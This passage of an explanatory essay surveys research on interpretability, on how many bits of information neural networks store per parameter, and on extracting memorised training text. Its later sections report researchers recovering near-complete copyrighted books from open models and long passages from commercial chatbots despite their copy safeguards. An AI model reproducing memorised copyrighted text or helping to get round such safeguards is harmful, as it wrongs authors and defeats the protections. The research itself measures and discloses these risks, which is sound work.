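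The main obstacle is that small errors can build up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of parameters separately, each simplification was close to the original. But the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. The gap could be much larger in a deep network. If the worst case doubled an error at every layer, 30 layers would multiply it by about a billion, even if the errors mostly cancelled out in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

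A proof also needs an exact definition of a right answer. Such a definition is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for good financial advice. The bank could define a narrower property, such as that changing the address never changes the decision. Proving this for a large language model would require methods that can handle many layers and billions of parameters, but these proofs cover only a single layer without neurons.

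### Networks trained to be readable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because one that always matched the model would be the model itself. For important decisions, she recommends avoiding the problem by using models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. She argues that these are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful quantities like income and debts.

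The bank could follow this advice for the figures in an application. But a short list of rules can't interpret a customer's letter, so the argument is weaker for tasks that require a language model. Some researchers have therefore tried to make language models easier to understand.

OpenAI's researchers did so by removing most of the connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained with most of their parameters forced to zero. On a set of simple tasks, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Switching off only the parts in a circuit severely impaired performance on the task. This check would reveal the redundancy in the earlier example, because switching off A alone has no effect while B still works.

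Setting more parameters to zero made the models easier to read but worse at predicting text. Using larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has thousands of times as many.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined the remaining nonzero parameters one at a time. It reports that people can state what a substantial share of them mean, which is not true of the parameters in ordinary models. But a correct list of meanings for single parameters would not explain how the parameters work together.

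Explaining a sparse model also doesn't explain the models that companies already use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and "bridges" that convert its activations into those of an existing ordinary model, and back. The training rewarded good predictions even when some layers came from the sparse model and others from the ordinary one. An explanation found in the sparse model would still need testing in the ordinary one, because the ordinary model could reach the same activations by different steps.

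Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, has built a much larger one. Its Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Madsen and colleagues trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Guide Labs created a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label the training text with them. Before the model's last step, a special layer expresses its activations in terms of these concepts. The score for a token y is then a sum,

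ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "refuse" is 3.0, with 1.2 from "missed payment", 0.8 from "debt" and 1.0 unexplained. Removing "missed payment" from this layer then lowers the score by exactly 1.2. Attribution graphs predict such effects only approximately.

The sum is exact, but it covers only the end of the computation. The special layer contains 4 per cent of the parameters, and a transformer that nobody has explained determines how strongly each concept is active. If the customer's address activated a concept called "credit risk", the sum would show the concept but not the address. A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. They say they don't claim that the entire model is understandable.

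To find out which words mattered, researchers replace a token with a mask and measure how the score changes. Missing words may make an ordinary language model behave oddly, but Steerling-8B was trained on masked text. The result can still mislead when the same information appears twice. For example, if the application gives both a street and a postcode, masking either one may change nothing, just as switching off one of two redundant neurons changes nothing. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, but this doesn't show that those texts caused the output.

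Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Less training also lowers scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making the model readable. A better test compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, the reduction didn't grow with scale, and the models' measures of readability improved. The company made these measurements itself, and the largest commercial models use far more computation than any model in the test.

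Steerling-8B also doesn't solve the problem that equally accurate models can have different explanations. Every training run uses the same library of concepts, which makes explanations easy to compare, but one run could still produce a model that relies on "debt" where another relies on "credit risk".

### When a partial explanation is enough

Neel Nanda once hoped that researchers would reverse-engineer networks completely. In an interview recorded in July 2025, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that this most ambitious vision was probably dead. He thinks networks are too complex and messy for interpretability to provide the guarantees some people want. "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough", he said, as quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*.

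Nanda still considers interpretability useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind moved from reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for AI safety. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a real problem and have a measurable result. To study hidden discrimination, for example, researchers could train ten models to use addresses and ten to ignore them, then test whether a method can tell which are which. Because they know the right answer, they can judge the method without a complete explanation of any of the models.

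Nanda also recommends trying simple methods first, such as asking the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to develop more complicated methods only after these fail. In the team's own comparison, probes detected harmful requests more reliably than sparse autoencoders did, which supports this advice.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging these tools by whether they improve a chosen measure. A method can score well for reasons unrelated to understanding. In an earlier experiment, people detected deceptive texts more accurately when an AI system highlighted words at random. A method that identifies models trained to use addresses might be detecting a side effect of that training, in which case it would fail on a model that learned to use addresses from ordinary data. Méloux and colleagues share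 Nanda's pragmatism but want practical tests to include null models and stated uncertainty too. Supporters of basic research also expect a real understanding of networks to have uses that nobody can predict now and that a fixed set of tasks can't measure.

How useful a partial explanation is depends on what someone needs to show. An inspector can prove that the bank's model uses addresses by finding one pair of applications that differ only in the address and lead to different decisions. The inspector can use a probe or an attribution graph to decide where to look, and even an unreliable lead is useful because the inspector can check it by running the model. If the bank wants to prove that addresses never affect a decision, a partial explanation isn't enough, because the part it leaves out could contain an exception.

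## How many bits can a trained network store?

The number of exceptions a network can store, such as the records of particular borrowers, depends on how much information its parameters can hold. Researchers measure this capacity by training networks on data with no patterns, which a network can learn only by memorizing it.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on random labels. They assigned each of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10 to one of ten classes at random. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, learned all 50,000 labels. On new photographs it was right 9.8 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. They hadn't adjusted the training settings, and training took longer only by a small constant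 factor. Networks could also fit the labels when random noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with 2n + d parameters can, in principle, give any labels to n different inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. Their network turns each input into a single number and has one neuron for each input. Suppose that three inputs become 1, 2 and 3, and that the outputs should be 1, 0 and 1. Three neurons have thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and each outputs the amount by which the number exceeds its threshold, or zero if it doesn't. For the number 1, only the first neuron is active, at 0.5, so a weight of 2 gives the right output. For the number 2, the first neuron contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the second, at 0.5, needs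 a weight of −6 to bring the output to 0. The third neuron then needs a weight of 10 to give the right output for the number 3. Each added neuron outputs zero for the earlier inputs, so its weight can be set without changing their outputs.

For CIFAR-10 this construction needs about 102,000 parameters, and the small Inception network had 16 times as many. The surprise was that ordinary training so easily found a solution that fitted the random labels.

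With the correct labels, the same network also fitted all the training photographs, and it was right about 86 per cent of the time on new ones. A perfect score on the training data therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned a general pattern or stored the answers. The experiment also ruled out the popular explanation that networks generalise because they are too limited to memorise their training data. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues, a network with such limits should have made many training errors on random labels. The network also generalised without regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage overly complicated solutions. These techniques raised its accuracy on new photographs from about 86 to 89 per cent.

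The experiment didn't show that networks memorise in the same way when the labels are correct. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them, including the wrong ones, and still did better than guessing on new photographs. Their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. One network can therefore generalise from some examples while memorising others. Even training on purely random labels can teach a network something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training sometimes helps a network learn a later task with different images, and sometimes hurts.

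The result is little help in estimating how much a network can hold. A random choice among ten classes contains log2 10, or 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels contain about 166,000 bits, which is only 0.1 bits for each parameter of the small Inception network. To find the limit, researchers have to give a network more than it can store.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Text makes the measurement harder, because a language model can assign a high probability to a text it has never seen. If a model completes "2 + 2 =" correctly, it may have stored that line or learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two possibilities with a reference model, which stands for what general patterns alone would predict. The number of bits a trained model has memorised about a text x is

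M(x) = −log2 p_ref(x) + log2 max{p_ref(x), p_trained(x)}

where p_ref and p_trained are the probabilities that the two models assign to the text. The first term is the code length under the reference model. The second subtracts the shorter of the two models' code lengths. If the reference model needs 120 bits for a customer's letter and the trained model needs 70, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If the trained model needs 130, the shorter code is still 120 bits, and the result is zero.

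Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2^100, a number with 31 digits. A reference model that is good at arithmetic gives these digits a high probability, so a trained model that writes them out saves little code length by comparison. The measure therefore counts the answer as generalisation, even though the trained model seems to have memorised the digits. This result depends on the reference model, and the same answer would look memorised if that model were bad at arithmetic.

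Random strings remove this dependence. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, picking each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so a string contains 704. Because the tokens are independent, neither other strings nor the earlier tokens in a string help to predict the next token. The best possible reference model therefore needs exactly 704 bits for each string. If a trained model needs fewer, its parameters must contain information about that particular string.

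The researchers trained small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on string sets of many different sizes. When a set was small, the models memorised all of it. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for 35,700 complete strings of 704 bits each. With ten times as many strings, the total stays about the same, so the model memorises an average of roughly 70 bits per string.

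Dividing the plateau by the number of parameters gives the capacity per parameter. It was about 3.6 bits overall, although individual designs ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 in the usual 16-bit format. Training with 32 bits per parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not add capacity. The estimate also predicted how much a model would memorise when the researchers changed the string length or vocabulary size, with an average error below 2 per cent.

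These figures are lower limits, because training may miss parameter values that would store more. One model levelled off at about 3.6 million bits on smaller sets of strings, but had memorised only 2 million bits when training ended on a set of 8 million strings. It was trained on each string about 256 times, over a million steps of 2,048 strings each. Morris and colleagues expect more training would have brought it closer to its capacity.

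### When real text exceeds the capacity

A model can use its parameters to learn patterns in text instead of memorising particular passages. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, after removing all duplicates. On small sets the models memorised the passages, and the total amount they memorised rose as the sets grew. Just before the data exceeded a model's capacity, its predictions for new text got worse as the training set grew. Beyond that point, its predictions improved and the total amount it memorised began to fall.

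A simple calculation suggests why running out of room could have this effect. Suppose that a model can hold a million bits and has to predict whether past borrowers repaid, and that each outcome takes one bit to store. With 500,000 borrowers, the model can store every outcome, and a general rule would not improve its predictions for them. With ten million borrowers, it can store at most a tenth of the outcomes. Suppose also that a rule takes 1,000 bits to store and is right 90 per cent of the time. The rule lowers the average code length from 1 bit to 0.47 bits per borrower, which saves about 5.3 million bits in total, whereas storing individual outcomes saves at most a million.

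Morris and colleagues offer this kind of sharing between examples as one possible explanation, but their experiment doesn't prove it. Some of the measured fall also comes from the choice of reference model, which in one version was larger and trained on much more text. Suppose a small model has stored a rare name, which saves 10 bits compared with the large model, but its worse predictions for the rest of the passage add 15 bits. The measure then gives zero for the passage, although the name is still in the parameters. Using a reference model of the same size reduces this problem, and measured memorisation still fell as the training set grew.

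A shortage of capacity also isn't necessary for generalisation. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero on reaching a prime number. With the prime 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7. The models were trained on half of all possible divisions and tested on the rest. Some had enough capacity to store all the training answers, but learned to solve new divisions without first going through a memorisation stage.

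Song and Ye's explanation is that a model tends towards whichever solution it can learn faster. They measured how long each model took to learn the division rule and to memorise the same number of random answers. Smaller models learned the rule faster than they memorised the answers. Larger models memorised faster, so they learned the training answers first and generalised only later, a delay known as grokking. The model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which the delay began, but was typically about 48 per cent larger. The models were tiny and the task was unusually regular, but the results show that a model can learn a rule without first filling its spare capacity with examples.

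The amount memorised also varies widely around the average for a set of texts. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more English web text than it could hold, and found that it memorised passages with rare words most. Of the 20 passages it memorised best, 17 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, that had been included by accident. General patterns of English don't help a model reproduce a Japanese sentence, so if it has seen too few examples to learn Japanese, it has to store the sentence itself.

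### Counting facts about invented people

A model that has stored 700 bits of random tokens may not be able to answer a question. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) counted stored facts instead of random tokens. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random name, date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and pronoun. A program wrote the people's biographies in varied wording, with sentences such as "She completed her education with a focus on Communications."

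Because the researchers chose the facts at random from lists of known length, they could calculate how much information each person added. There were 67,200 possible dates of birth, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. Multiplying these gives about 2 × 10^14 combinations, so specifying one takes 47.6 bits. Names add a little more, because the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names appear in the dataset.

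The capacity ratio divides what the model has learned about N people by its number of parameters P:

R = N × [(log2 N₀ − L_name) + (log2 S₀ − L_facts)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of facts. L_name and L_facts are the model's average code lengths, in bits, for a person's name and for the correct facts about that person. A model that has learned none of the facts needs 47.6 bits to encode them, so the formula counts 0 bits of knowledge for them. With a million people, a perfect model needs 0 bits for the facts and about 19.9 bits to pick out one name, so it has learned (27.3 − 19.9) + 47.6, or about 55 bits per person. The formula leaves out the wording of the sentences, which would otherwise count as knowledge.

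After training with 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in training, in any wording. At 2 bits per parameter, the million people in the example need about 27 million parameters. The result held for deep and wide models from 1 million to 500 million parameters. It also held for newer designs and for models without neurons, so attention layers can store facts too. The models could use most of this knowledge to answer questions, though that depended on training with varied wording.

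With only 100 exposures, the ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Facts that are rare in the training text therefore take more parameters per bit than common ones, or aren't stored at all. The network's design also mattered more with less training. The type of neuron layer used in the LLaMA and Mistral models, which is harder to train, lowered the ratio by a factor of up to 1.3, and removing the neurons lowered it by a factor of more than 1.5.

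Song and Ye trained tiny models on random answers and found that the number of passes through the data a model needed depended mainly on f, the share of its capacity that the data would fill, and was roughly 12.1 × e^(11.1f). By this formula, a model needs about 37 passes to fill a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 to fill half. The formula covers only values of f up to about 0.5. If larger models behave at all similarly, using the last part of their capacity would take an extremely large number of passes.

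### Rounded parameters and junk data

Companies often round a model's parameters after training to save memory, which is called quantisation. An 8-bit parameter has 256 possible values, so P of them can hold at most 8P bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding from 16 to 8 bits made almost no difference to the knowledge stored in the models, even in those already at their limit of 2 bits per parameter. These models therefore used about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the amount stored to 0.7 bits per parameter, although a 4-bit parameter has room for 2. This shows a weakness of rounding after training, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that training a model with 4-bit parameters from the start may avoid the loss.

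Junk training data had a larger effect. In one experiment, seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the models to learn anything about them. The useful facts still got 100 exposures each, but the models stored about 20 times less of them than models trained without the junk. The junk slowed the learning of the useful facts rather than using up the models' capacity, since they learned almost none of it. Even after 1,000 exposures to the useful facts, models trained with junk stored 1.3 times less of them than models trained without it stored after 100.

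When the junk seven eighths came from biographies of only 1,000 people, the models stored as many useful facts as they did without junk. Starting each useful biography with a special token also helped, reducing the loss after 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org, from which a model could learn to prioritize the text after it. Real web pages fall between random junk and endless repetition, so none of these factors applies directly to a commercial model.

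### The smallest model that knows every fact

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) appears to contradict the idea that networks store a fixed number of bits per parameter. The researchers looked for the smallest transformer that could learn a list of random facts without error. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", and the model had to name the object. The researchers varied the model's dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and searched thoroughly for the best training settings.

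In models with one layer, the smallest sufficient dimension d grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

d ≈ 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

The models needed a dimension of about 10 for 1,560 facts and only 19 for 32 times as many (49,920). Basareh and colleagues conclude that language models may be able to hold much more knowledge than earlier measurements suggested.

Their own count of all the parameters does little to support this conclusion. Every subject and object in their data had its own token, so the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers had to grow with the number of facts. The model for 49,920 facts had 4,617 parameters in its layer and about 316,000 in the table. The facts contained about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits for each parameter in the layer. A 32-bit number can't hold 152 bits, so most of the information must have been in the table. Counting all the parameters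 gives 2.18 bits each, and the figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 in the six largest datasets.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used progressively fewer subjects and objects and more relations. The table shrank, and the smallest sufficient dimension rose from 6 to about 45. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, almost all the parameters were in the table, and the total works out at about 2.2 bits per parameter. With 96 subjects and 96 relations, about three quarters of the parameters were in the layer, and the total was still about 1.8. The apparently much better rate of storage therefore mainly reflects how the parameters are divided between the table and the layer.

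Basareh and colleagues also cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N facts with a number of parameters that grows roughly with the square root of N. A million yes-or-no facts would take on the order of 1,000 parameters, and each would have to hold about 1,000 bits. The theorem sets no limit on the precision of each parameter, but real parameters have at most 32 bits.

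### Why the measurements differ

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Facts about invented people | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Facts about invented people | about 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, without any errors | 2.0 to 2.2 |
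| Song and Ye | Random answers | about 0.8 |

The amount of training explains part of the range. Morris and colleagues' model with 6.86 million parameters could hold 35,700 strings, and training on a set of that size repeated each string about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 exposures. But Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 and still found only about 2 bits, so longer training can't fully explain the higher figure.

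The studies also count different things. Morris and colleagues count all 64 tokens of a string and give credit for strings a model has only partly learned. Basareh and colleagues count only the object of each fact and accept a model only if it makes no mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li give partial credit but don't count the wording of the biographies, although learning English sentences uses some of the models' parameters. When they used only one fixed wording for each person's biography, the ratio fell slightly, presumably because the models also stored the order of the sentences.

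Song and Ye count only the answers, as Basareh and colleagues do, but they find less than half as many bits. Training settings are a likely reason. When Basareh and colleagues limited their search to the learning rate and the batch size, the dimension their models needed grew far faster with the number of facts than it did with the full search. A low figure can therefore mean that training failed to use capacity the model had. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require a single experiment with the same models and training on all four kinds of data.

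### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a recent language model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model can hold

8 × 10^9 × 3.6 = 28.8 × 10^9 bits

or 3.6 gigabytes, since a byte has 8 bits. Dividing by 15 trillion gives about 0.002 bits for each training token, which is one bit for every 520 tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the model holds 2 gigabytes, or about 0.001 bits per token. Naming one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 without any help takes almost 17 bits. The model can't possibly contain a copy of its training text.

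The 28.8 billion bits could store 1.4 billion random six-digit customer numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks comes to less than 14 billion bits, so it would fit even if the network stored only 2 bits per parameter. That estimate is rough, because nobody has a precise way to count the facts in a textbook. Capacity measures only the amount of information, since a false statement takes up as much room as a true one.

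The average of 0.002 bits per token doesn't show how unevenly a model uses its capacity. If a passage of 64 tokens takes 200 bits to store, 28.8 billion bits are enough for 144 million complete passages, or only 0.06 per cent of the training text. A model that stored only those passages would have the same average as one that stored a little information about every passage. Repetition makes uneven storage likely, because a passage that appears 1,000 times in the training text needs storing only once and gives the model 1,000 opportunities to learn it. A low average therefore doesn't rule out that the model can reproduce some passages word for word, including ones that contain private data.

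The 3.6 gigabytes are also a limit on what the model can store, not a measurement of what it contains. Morris and colleagues reached this limit with random strings, where every bit had to go towards storing particular examples. A language model also uses its parameters for grammar, arithmetic and everything else it has learned. The memorised details that prevent a short explanation can fill only the remaining capacity, and these experiments don't show how much remains in a model of this size.

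### From small models to the largest ones

The model in this calculation is 400 times as large as the largest that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings, and 16 times as large as the largest in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments. The largest commercial models are bigger still. If the number of bits stored per parameter stays constant from 1 million to 500 million parameters, it may well do so in larger models, but nobody has tested this by filling a model that has hundreds of billions of parameters. A single run with ten million invented people took Allen-Zhu and Li 8.5 days on 64 specialised processors.

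A test on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, gives some indirect support at an intermediate size. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how well an observer could tell whether a passage had been in the training data, judging only by how well the model predicts it. This should be easy when the capacity is large compared with the data and impossible when it is very small. They chose three dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. The ratio of capacity to data is therefore still informative at that size. The results are weaker evidence for the exact figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, because the researchers had fitted the formula to smaller models and a different capacity per parameter might have led to similar predictions.

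Many large models also differ from the test models by using a mixture of experts, which affects how much they can store. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 experts that used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, and its capacity per parameter was lower than an ordinary model's by a factor of only 1.3. This suggests that capacity estimates should count all the parameters, at least in small models with enough training.

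The number of exposures is a greater source of uncertainty. A famous fact may appear in the training text a million times, while a detail about a small town may appear twice. The experiments with 100 and 1,000 exposures provide little evidence about how well a model learns such rare details, and the junk experiments suggest that the rest of the training text can make them much harder to learn. A commercial model may therefore be far from full, even though it was trained on much more text than it could store.

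*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates how many parameters a model has from the facts it knows, which is useful when a company keeps the size secret. An estimate based only on the published ratios would have a wide margin of error. A model that had stored 16 billion bits would have 16 billion parameters at 1 bit each, but about 4.4 billion at 3.6 bits each.

The same paper cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model trained for 100 passes through the data would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Basareh and colleagues object that Lu and colleagues' results kept improving up to about 1,000 passes, so a smaller model might be enough if trained for longer.

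## How much of its training text can a model reproduce word for word?

A model can't hold a copy of all its training text, but it may hold some passages in full. Researchers look for these passages by extraction, which means getting the model to output them. If the model outputs a long passage of training text that wasn't in the prompt, the information must have come from its parameters. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't hold the passage, because another prompt might have worked. Any figure for how much a model can reproduce also depends on what the researchers count as a reproduction.

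### What counts as extraction

The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50, about 37 words. In the simplest version, the model always picks its most likely next token, so each prompt has a single output and the result is yes or no.

Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many outputs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate the probability of the exact continuation:

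p = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_50

Here p_t is the probability of the correct token at position t, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Running the model once over the passage gives all 50 probabilities, so the researchers don't have to generate thousands of outputs. They count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in 1,000.

These definitions can disagree about the same passage. Suppose every correct token has a probability of 0.9 in passage A and 0.8 in passage C. In passage B, 49 of the correct tokens have a probability of 1, but at the one remaining position the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token has 0.6.

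| Passage | Extracted if the model always picks its likeliest token? | Probability of the exact continuation | Extracted at 0.1%? | Extracted at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5% | yes | no |
| B | no | 40% | yes | yes |
| C | yes | 0.0014% | no | no |

The simplest test misses B, which a user picking randomly would get in two attempts out of five, and counts C, which would take about 70,000 attempts. Length also affects whether a passage counts. If the continuation of A were 100 tokens long instead of 50, its probability would fall to 0.0027 per cent, too low to count at either threshold.

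Exact matching also misses passages with trivial differences, such as "Mom" for "Mum". *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact continuation had zero probability, but continuations within five small edits of it had a combined probability of 86 per cent.

Accepting much shorter matches can instead overstate how much a model has memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on models with additional training, reported that some could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches of only five words. The prompts were detailed summaries of the book's excerpts, which could reveal some of the wording, and the figure pools 100 outputs per excerpt.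 If each output had a 2 per cent chance of matching a given word of the book as part of some common phrase, the chance of at least one match in 100 independent outputs would be 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent, even if the model had memorised nothing.

The paper removed phrases that also appeared in the prompt, and Cooper accepts that its longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. But he objects that it didn't run the same test on books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the headline figure is coincidence.

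### Size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. All three relationships were log-linear, so each tenfold increase in model size, repetition or prompt length added roughly the same amount to the share of text reproduced. The pattern was less consistent across different model families.

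*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found the same effects of size and repetition in models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. When a text had few duplicates, models were less likely to memorise it if its structure was complex. Morris and colleagues found that a model memorised passages with rare words most, but both findings can be true because they measured memorisation in bits, and an unusual passage has more bits to store. A model can therefore store more information about such a passage and still fail to reproduce it.

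A low extraction rate can understate what a model holds, because longer prompts can extract more text. With prompts of 50 tokens, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. With prompts of 800 tokens, they could extract nearly 80 per cent from the same model, with its parameters unchanged.

### Whole books in open models

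Carlini's team and others mostly measured averages over random passages, which give little information about any particular book. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with published parameters. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies used for training. The researchers chose 100 at random and picked the others deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

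For each book, they tested a passage of 100 tokens, moved ten characters forward and tested again until they reached the end. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They then calculated what share of the book's characters lay in at least one continuation above a chosen probability. The table shows this share for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta:

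| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

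Meta trained both Llama models on Books3 and they are similar in size, yet the newer one held far more of *Harry Potter*, so training choices must matter as well as size. The trend towards more extraction from larger models also doesn't hold for every book. For *Sandman Slim*, the much smaller Pythia model had a slightly larger share above 50 per cent than Llama 3.1 70B.

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, and about half of *The Alchemist*. Its extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6 per cent, so a company could truthfully quote a low average for a model that had memorised nearly all of some books.

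To check that these weren't coincidences, the researchers tested books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation had a probability above 10^−13 per cent, far below the threshold of 0.1 per cent. They also tested Phi 4, a model that wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. From one Books3 book, they could extract only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which the model had probably seen elsewhere.

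These tests give the model 50 tokens of the real book each time, so they don't show that anyone could extract the whole book. Cooper and colleagues also tried to do that with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words and let it continue from its own output, using a method that compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable. The only other text they supplied was the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case that isn't representative of most of the books they tested.

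### Books in commercial models

Companies add safeguards to their chatbots to prevent this kind of copying, and outsiders can't read the probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, nevertheless recovered long passages from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For the first Harry Potter book, their best runs recovered:

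| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The researchers also recovered at least 94 per cent of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. Even so, the 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that they recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words.

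Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they tested each one with different settings. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 per cent may reflect its safeguards more than its memory. The results also don't show how much newer models would reproduce.

### Why a model may need to memorise rare examples

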